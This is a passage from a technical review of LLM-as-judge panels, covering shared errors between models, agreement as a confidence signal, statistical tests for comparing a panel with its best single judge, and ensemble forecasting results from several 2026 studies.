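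The expected figures are a much stricter baseline than random picks. They are based on how often each language model gave the same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and the same correct mark, so they account for habits such as marking harshly. But confident errors are an extreme sample. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models repeated its answer 9 to 34 percentage points more often than expected, depending on the set.

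Many of these errors are also debatable. Where several people marked the same text, they disagreed on 62 of the 72 sampled errors. The evidence from a separate set of medical chatbot replies is cleaner, because the physicians who marked them were unanimous on 11 of the 12 sampled errors. The language models still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected.

Rao and Callison-Burch also calculated what a jury of the three language models would have decided, using the median score on graded scales and the majority on yes-or-no criteria. The jury tied with the most accurate of the four judges (the three models and Jev) on one set and trailed on the other eight, by up to 12.8 points, though only three of the gaps were statistically significant. With Jev added as a fourth juror, the jury's best result was one point above the most accurate judge, which could be chance.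 The jury of three repeated 82 of Jev's 84 confident errors.

The researchers chose the best judge using the same cases they tested it on, which favours that judge, and they gave all the jurors equal votes. But weighting the votes would not have helped much on the graded scales, because all four judges were wrong about the same marks, which made up 17% to 32% of the total in six sets and 64% in the seventh, a set of essays by language learners.

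On the essays, the human markers gave one of the top two levels 36% of the time, while Jev and the language models gave them no more than about 4% of the time in any set of marks. Some of this gap comes from rounding, because nearly half of the human marks lay halfway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up. A shared error that is always in the same direction is also easier to fix than most, because if known answers show that every member marks too low, the designer can raise all their marks before combining them.

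### Agreement as a sign of confidence

Many systems accept a verdict when the members agree and send it to a person when they don't. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested the simplest version, a panel of copies of one model. Students in a graduate course had put hard science and maths questions to models from the GPT-4.1 family, 50 times each, producing 265,000 answers. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one.

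Accuracy tended to rise with agreement, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model and the test. GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science questions, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller model that reasoned step by step reached that level of agreement less often, and its most common answer was wrong in 28% of the cases where it did.

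Part of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and it chose the same content as before only 35% of the time. The sample is small, but shuffling the options separately for each member is easy and keeps a shared preference for one position from being counted as agreement.

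Models from different companies sometimes agreed on wrong answers too. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Their preferences for particular letters would explain about five of those 10 matches. With Claude Opus 4.7, the wrong answers matched on six of 12 questions, which could be chance. Nobody recorded which versions of the GPT models the students used, and a few questions may have wrong answer keys.

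Agreement between different models looks more useful in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026). Its panel was unanimous but wrong on only six of 198 science problems, and two of these were not real shared errors. The other four came from shared conventions or assumptions, such as reporting a chemical quantity per mole when the problem required something else. Kohli's MNLI panel was also more accurate when it agreed, scoring 90.9% on unanimous items and 63.1% on the rest. Sending split votes to a person therefore makes sense, but the designer should measure the error rate of unanimous verdicts on questions with known answers before accepting them unchecked.

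Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without known answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask each member about both separately. If two members both say that one lake is deeper than another and also that it is shallower, they must have accepted the same false claim. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their answers. In the remaining cases, at least one of the two had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which can't be distinguished from a correct judgement without known answers.

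## Testing the panel against a single judge

Even after measuring how many errors the members share, a designer still has to test whether the panel beats its best single judge on new cases. Published comparisons often favor the panel unfairly. Some use the test cases themselves to choose the winning panel, others compare the panel with a weak judge from outside it, and many give the panel far more computation than the single judge.

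### A fair comparison

As with learned weights, the final comparison needs cases that were not used to choose the members, fit the weights or pick the best single judge.

*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, illustrates the problem with choosing and testing a panel on the same questions. Its researchers searched for the five-model panel with the highest score on 359 multiple-choice questions. That panel answered 92.5% correctly, compared with 90.0% for the best single model, a lead of about nine questions. Because the panel was chosen for its score on those questions, the researchers treat the lead as an upper limit, not as evidence about performance on new ones.

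Hindsight made a similar difference in *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), which tested 12 models on 3,076 medical questions. A majority vote of all 12 answered 88.0% correctly, while the best single model scored 88.3% at about a tenth of the cost. The researchers then tried every possible committee, and the best four-member committee reached 89.4% at 3.1 times the cost of the single model. A committee chosen in advance would probably have scored lower. Hindsight can also favour the single judge, which is why more of Kim's panels beat their best member when Kim picked that member using separate questions.

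The models may also have seen public test questions during training. In the medical study, the strongest models could reconstruct about one question in four from its answer options alone, although their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct. The safest test cases are newer than every member's training data.

### How many cases a one-point gain needs

Suppose the panel is the weighted one from earlier, with a 90% expert and three independent 70% laypeople, and is right 91.0% of the time. On 1,000 yes-or-no claims, it agrees with the expert on about 942, so only the other 58 can show which of the two is better. The panel gets about 34 of those right and the expert 24.

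If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. A coin tossed 58 times splits at least as unevenly as 34 to 24 about a quarter of the time, so 1,000 claims are too few to show the panel's advantage. This comparison is called *McNemar's test*. With larger numbers, the designer can calculate

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

where $b$ is the number of cases that only the panel gets right and $c$ the number that only the single judge gets right. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Here it is 10/7.6, or 1.3. If a question has more than two answers, both can be wrong in different ways, and those cases do not count either.

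To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain $g$, the test needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.85\, d}{g^2}$$

cases, where $d$ is the share of cases on which exactly one of the two is right.

| Share on which exactly one is right | Cases needed for a one-point gain | Cases needed for a three-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9%, as in the example | 4,600 | 510 |
| 10% | 7,850 | 870 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 1,740 |

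Treating the two paired accuracies as if they came from separate samples would raise the first figure from 4,600 to about 13,500. Most studies in this field use 100 to 3,000 cases, so they could easily miss a one-point gain or report one that isn't there.

A non-significant result does not show that the panel and the judge are equally good. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore allow three outcomes. Two judges differ if the 95% confidence interval for the gap excludes zero, they are at parity if the 90% interval lies within five points of zero, and otherwise the comparison is inconclusive. Since panels rarely gain more than a few points, a designer should use a margin smaller than five points.

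### Matching the cost

A panel of five strong models makes five model calls per case, so the single judge should have a similar amount of compute. It could reason for longer, read more evidence, or answer five times and take the majority answer.

Asking a judge each question twice can show that taking a majority vote over more repeats would help little. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows that two separate answers to each yes-or-no question in a set with known answers are enough to bound how much any number of votes could improve accuracy. The simplest bound is the share of cases on which the two answers differ. If the judge has a chance $p$ of being right on a particular case, and $p$ is above one half, a very large vote raises that chance to 1, a gain of $1-p$. The two answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at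 least as large as that gain. If $p$ is below one half, voting makes accuracy worse. So if a judge's two answers differ on only 4% of cases, even a thousand repeats cannot add more than four percentage points to its accuracy.

Small open models seem to rarely contradict themselves. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five of them each question 25 times at a moderate and at a high level of randomness. The most common answer changed between the two levels in 2.9% of cases.

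### Panels that beat a single judge

In 2024, Verga and colleagues compared a panel of three models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4 as a single judge. Much of the panel's lead over GPT-4 came from the prompt. In the question-answering tests, the judges only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference answer, and GPT-4 seems to have relied too much on outside knowledge. When the researchers added an instruction not to overthink the task, GPT-4's agreement with human graders on one dataset rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

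The same prompt raised Haiku's agreement from 0.749 to 0.757 but lowered the panel's from 0.763 to 0.699, mainly because GPT-3.5 did much worse with it. If the panel and the single judges each use their better prompt, the panel leads GPT-4 by about 0.04 instead of 0.14, and Haiku by less than 0.01.

The panel's ranking of nine chatbots was also closer to that of human users, with a Kendall's tau of 0.778, compared with 0.667 for GPT-4 and 0.730 for the panel's best member. Nine chatbots form only 36 pairs, and the panel put 32 of them in the same order as users did, while GPT-4 put 30. A more convincing advantage is that a mixed panel dilutes a judge's favouritism towards related models. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, although users had placed it fourth.

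*SynthAVE* gives stronger evidence for panels because it compares a panel with its own best member. The task was to decide whether a product listing supports a statement such as "the colour is silver", contradicts it or leaves it open. Seven models, each with three different prompts, judged 12,726 listings in four languages. The majority vote of these 21 judges was right on 95.2% of the listings, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge and 88.0% for the average one.

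Using different models helped more than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%. The best model reached only 92.9% with all three prompts, so a single model would probably not have matched the panel even with more calls.

However, the answer key depended partly on the panel's own votes. A program had created every listing with an intended label. When the panel's majority matched that label, which happened on 88.9% of listings, the researchers accepted the label without review. An expert decided only the rest. On the accepted listings, the majority is therefore correct by definition, so any judge that disagrees with it is marked wrong.

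In an audit, an expert checked 400 of the accepted listings and overturned 12. At that rate, about 2.1% of all listings have a wrong label that the panel shares, and correcting them would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93.1%. The corrections would raise the best judge's accuracy where it had been right and lower it where it had made the same mistake. If it had been right on half of those listings and shared the panel's error on the other half, it would stay at 92.1%, and the panel's lead would shrink from three points to one. The lead would vanish if the judge had been right on about three-quarters of them. The panel probably did beat its best member, but by less than three points.

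### Polling without a way to check answers

Other panels gained almost nothing over a single judge. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten three-member panels from its five best small judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the worst 88.82%, compared with 89.55% for the best judge alone. The best panel gained only 0.06 points, even though picking it after seeing the results should have favoured the panels.

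The broadest negative result comes from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who wanted to know whether more votes can replace a way to check answers. Their five models ranged from Gemma 3 4B to Qwen3-235B. They combined the 25 answers from each model, then pooled all five models for 125 votes per question. They tried five rules:

- majority vote
- the most confident answer
- votes weighted by stated confidence
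- votes weighted by how popular each model expected its answer to be
- the surprisingly popular rule

Unlike Ai and colleagues, they asked the models to predict how other models would answer, as the original surprisingly popular rule requires.

No voting rule consistently beat a single answer, even though the bar was low. The researchers compared the votes with an average single answer, not with the best model. The abstract mentions five benchmarks, but the paper gives voting results for only four, and some of these are more informative about voting than others.

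On 100 factual yes-or-no questions, taking the majority of 25 answers raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9% but left GPT-OSS-120B's at 80%. With so few questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about eight points, so the test could have missed a useful gain. On 100 forecasting questions, every rule and every individual model did about as well as a coin toss, so there was little knowledge for a vote to recover.

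The third test used 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and the researchers report an accuracy of 5.7%. The exam's creators had screened out questions that leading models could answer, so a vote among models was likely to do badly. The result shows that a panel can be confidently wrong, but not how often that happens on ordinary questions.

The common-sense results look suspicious. GPT-OSS-20B's single answers were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority answers were right only 38.9% of the time. That is possible only if many of the votes were close. Close votes should often change when the researchers change the randomness, but the majority answer on this test changed in just 1.5% of cases. The drop may therefore come from how the program read or counted the answers.

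The researchers also gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, but some pairs of models still agreed clearly more often than they would by chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. Models therefore share answering habits as well as mistaken beliefs.

### Why a checker changes the result

If a program can check each answer, as software tests do for code and proof checkers do for formal mathematics, a panel needs only one correct answer instead of a majority. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts. The probability that at least one of 25 independent attempts is right is $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93%, in which case the checker will find it. A vote would probably choose a wrong answer.

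A checker can't help when every attempt is wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues collected 200 answers from each model to each of 128 competition-style maths problems. Depending on the model, the most common answer was wrong on 3.9% to 25.8% of the problems. On those problems, a single mistake accounted for 65% to 87% of the wrong answers.

They argue that voting succeeds in mathematics because a checker can remove wrong answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. In tests by Choi and colleagues, an ordinary majority vote among five copies of a model beat a single copy, with no checker involved. Voting also helps because correct answers to a maths problem all match, while wrong answers can be spread over many different numbers. On a harder set of maths problems in the same study, the most common wrong answer made up 20% to 63% of all wrong answers.

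Everyone who gets a yes-or-no question wrong gives the same wrong answer, so these questions are a harder test of voting than the researchers suggest when they call them the most favourable setting. Their results therefore apply best to true-or-false fact-checking and less well to questions with many possible answers.

The ICML 2026 version of *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* suggests using the models' answers to flag questions that need more checking. That could involve looking up evidence, running a tool or asking a person, each of which adds information that the votes do not contain.

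### Forecasts and estimates

When panel members estimate a number, one may guess too high and another too low, so their errors can cancel out. Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, asked GPT-4o mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 11B to estimate people's weights, objects' weights and product prices from photographs, using 100 for each task. The median of the three models' estimates was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses.

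Beating the average guess is a low bar for a median, because the middle of three guesses can never be the one furthest from the truth. The abstract says that the panel outperformed any single model, but according to the results section, individual models sometimes had lower errors. The paper's better argument is that no model was best on every task, so the median is a reasonable choice for someone who can't test the models first. Repeated guesses from one model added cost and little accuracy. Better information helped far more. Including the product's title reduced the panel's average error on prices from 88% to 45%.

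*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared several ways of combining probability forecasts from 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and five small models. The yes-or-no questions came from Manifold Markets, where people bet play money on future events. The main test used 94 questions whose outcomes became known after every model's training data ended. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

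| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.343 |
| Plain average | 0.313 |
| Neural network trained on 160 older questions | 0.264 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression trained on the same 160 questions | 0.241 |

Both trained rules scored better than every individual model. But always answering 50% also scores better than the plain average and even the neural network. Much of the gain could therefore come from pulling overconfident forecasts towards 50%, which temperature scaling can do for a single model. The study doesn't include a single model recalibrated this way as a baseline.

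Given one statement that came true and one that did not, the trained logistic regression assigned the higher probability to the true one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain average. Douven attributes the gain to differences between the models' errors, because a model's weight was related to how independent its errors were and hardly at all to its accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative. The weights were learned from only 160 questions, so a new set of questions might produce quite different ones.

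Some models may also have known the outcomes of the training questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 69.9% of the questions settled before its training data ended and on 44.2% of later ones. On the original 208 questions, the small models' average forecast had a Brier score 35.8% worse than the larger models' average, but on the 94 clean questions the gap was 8.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. A designer who tries to pick the best single forecaster using old questions may instead pick the model with the most recent training data.

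Some forecasting studies compare model panels with people. Douven describes an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, published in 2024, in which the median of 12 models' forecasts on 31 questions in a live tournament was statistically indistinguishable from the forecasts of a crowd of 925 people. Thirty-one questions are too few to rule out a sizeable difference, and matching a human crowd doesn't show that 12 models are better than one. According to Talebirad and colleagues, averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better than showing the human median to the models.

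The models compare less favourably with people in Douven's own test. In August 2025, when the most recent training data ended, the market's prices had a Brier score of 0.132, compared with 0.266 for the average of the 15 models (lower is better). Traders can react to news and to each other's bets, so they are a much tougher standard than a crowd of volunteers who each make a forecast.

### What separates the results

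Much of the apparent conflict arises because studies compare panels against different baselines. Panels usually beat their average member and sometimes beat a weaker judge from outside the panel. Clear wins over the best member are rarer, and several of them rely on hindsight.

A panel also has less to gain when one member is much more accurate than the others. If three independent members with equal votes are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, almost ten points better than any of them. If their accuracies are 90%, 75% and 75%, which also average 80%, the majority is right 90.0% of the time, the same as the best member. At 96%, 72% and 72%, with the same average, the majority is right 90.5% of the time, more than five points worse than the best member.

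Panels with similar average error correlations can differ in how much they improve on their best judge. The correlation was 0.36 in *SynthAVE* and 0.39 in Kohli's nine-model panel on MNLI, and in both the best judge was about four points better than the average one. But the *SynthAVE* panel beat its best judge by three points, and Kohli's by only 0.2. One difference is how often all the judges were wrong together. An audit of 100 unanimous verdicts in *SynthAVE* found no mistakes, while 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts in Kohli's panel were wrong. Some of this contrast may come from the answer keys, since *SynthAVE*'s relied partly on the panel's own votes and MNLI's on human annotators who often disagreed.

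Choosing members whose errors overlap less can improve a panel slightly. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, started with the five or seven most accurate of 32 models and replaced at most two of them with models that ranked 15th or lower. Across four datasets, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points over the original panel, not over the best single judge.

| Study | Panel | Yardstick | Outcome |
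|---|---|---|---|
| Verga and colleagues | 3 small models | GPT-4, not on the panel | Panel ahead, but by much less after a better prompt for GPT-4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 7 models with 3 prompts each | Best member | 95.2% against 92.1%, with an answer key that favours the panel |
| *BioEVAL* | 5 models | Best single model | 92.5% against 90.0%, with the panel chosen in hindsight |
| *SLMJury* | 3 small models | Best member | 89.61% against 89.55% for the best of ten panels |
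| Nananukul and Kejriwal | 12 models | Best member | 88.0% against 88.3%, at ten times the cost |
| Kohli | 9 models | Best member | Level on one dataset, 2.5 to 6.5 points behind on three |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | 25 answers per model, or 125 from five models | Average single answer | No consistent gain |
| Talebirad and colleagues | 3 models | Individual guesses | Closer to the truth than 68% of them |
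| Douven | 15 models | Plain average of the panel | Brier score of 0.241 against 0.313, but 0.250 for always answering 50% |

### One judge, a panel or a second opinion

The best single judge should be the default, and any spare budget should go to better evidence and a better prompt. This applies especially when one judge is far more accurate than the others, or when a fair test finds no clear gain from adding them.

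A panel is worth using if it beats that judge on new cases when the judge is given a similar budget. This is most likely when the panel's models are similarly accurate, come from different companies, and are rarely wrong when they all agree. A panel is also reasonable when there are too few known answers to identify the best judge, since a vote usually beats a member picked at random. Panels are also useful for comparing chatbots, because a single judge may favour chatbots from its own model family.

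If most cases are easy, a single judge that passes on the doubtful ones may do better than either a panel or a judge working alone. Suppose a judge is right on 94% of the 900 claims it is confident about and 60% of the 100 it finds doubtful. Its overall accuracy is 90.6%. Sending the doubtful claims to a person who gets 90% of them right raises this to 93.6%. Sending them to a second model that also gets only 60% of them right doesn't raise it at all, however accurate that model is on the other claims.

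Language models often make poor second judges for this reason. Rao and Callison-Burch found that passing a cheap judge's doubtful verdicts to a language model saved money but gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds. A person, a database or a program that can test the answer is more likely than a language model to be right where the first judge is wrong.

A panel can also hand off cases on which its judges disagree. In *SynthAVE*, fewer than 70% of the judges backed the winning verdict on about 11% of listings, and those listings contained roughly half of the panel's known errors.
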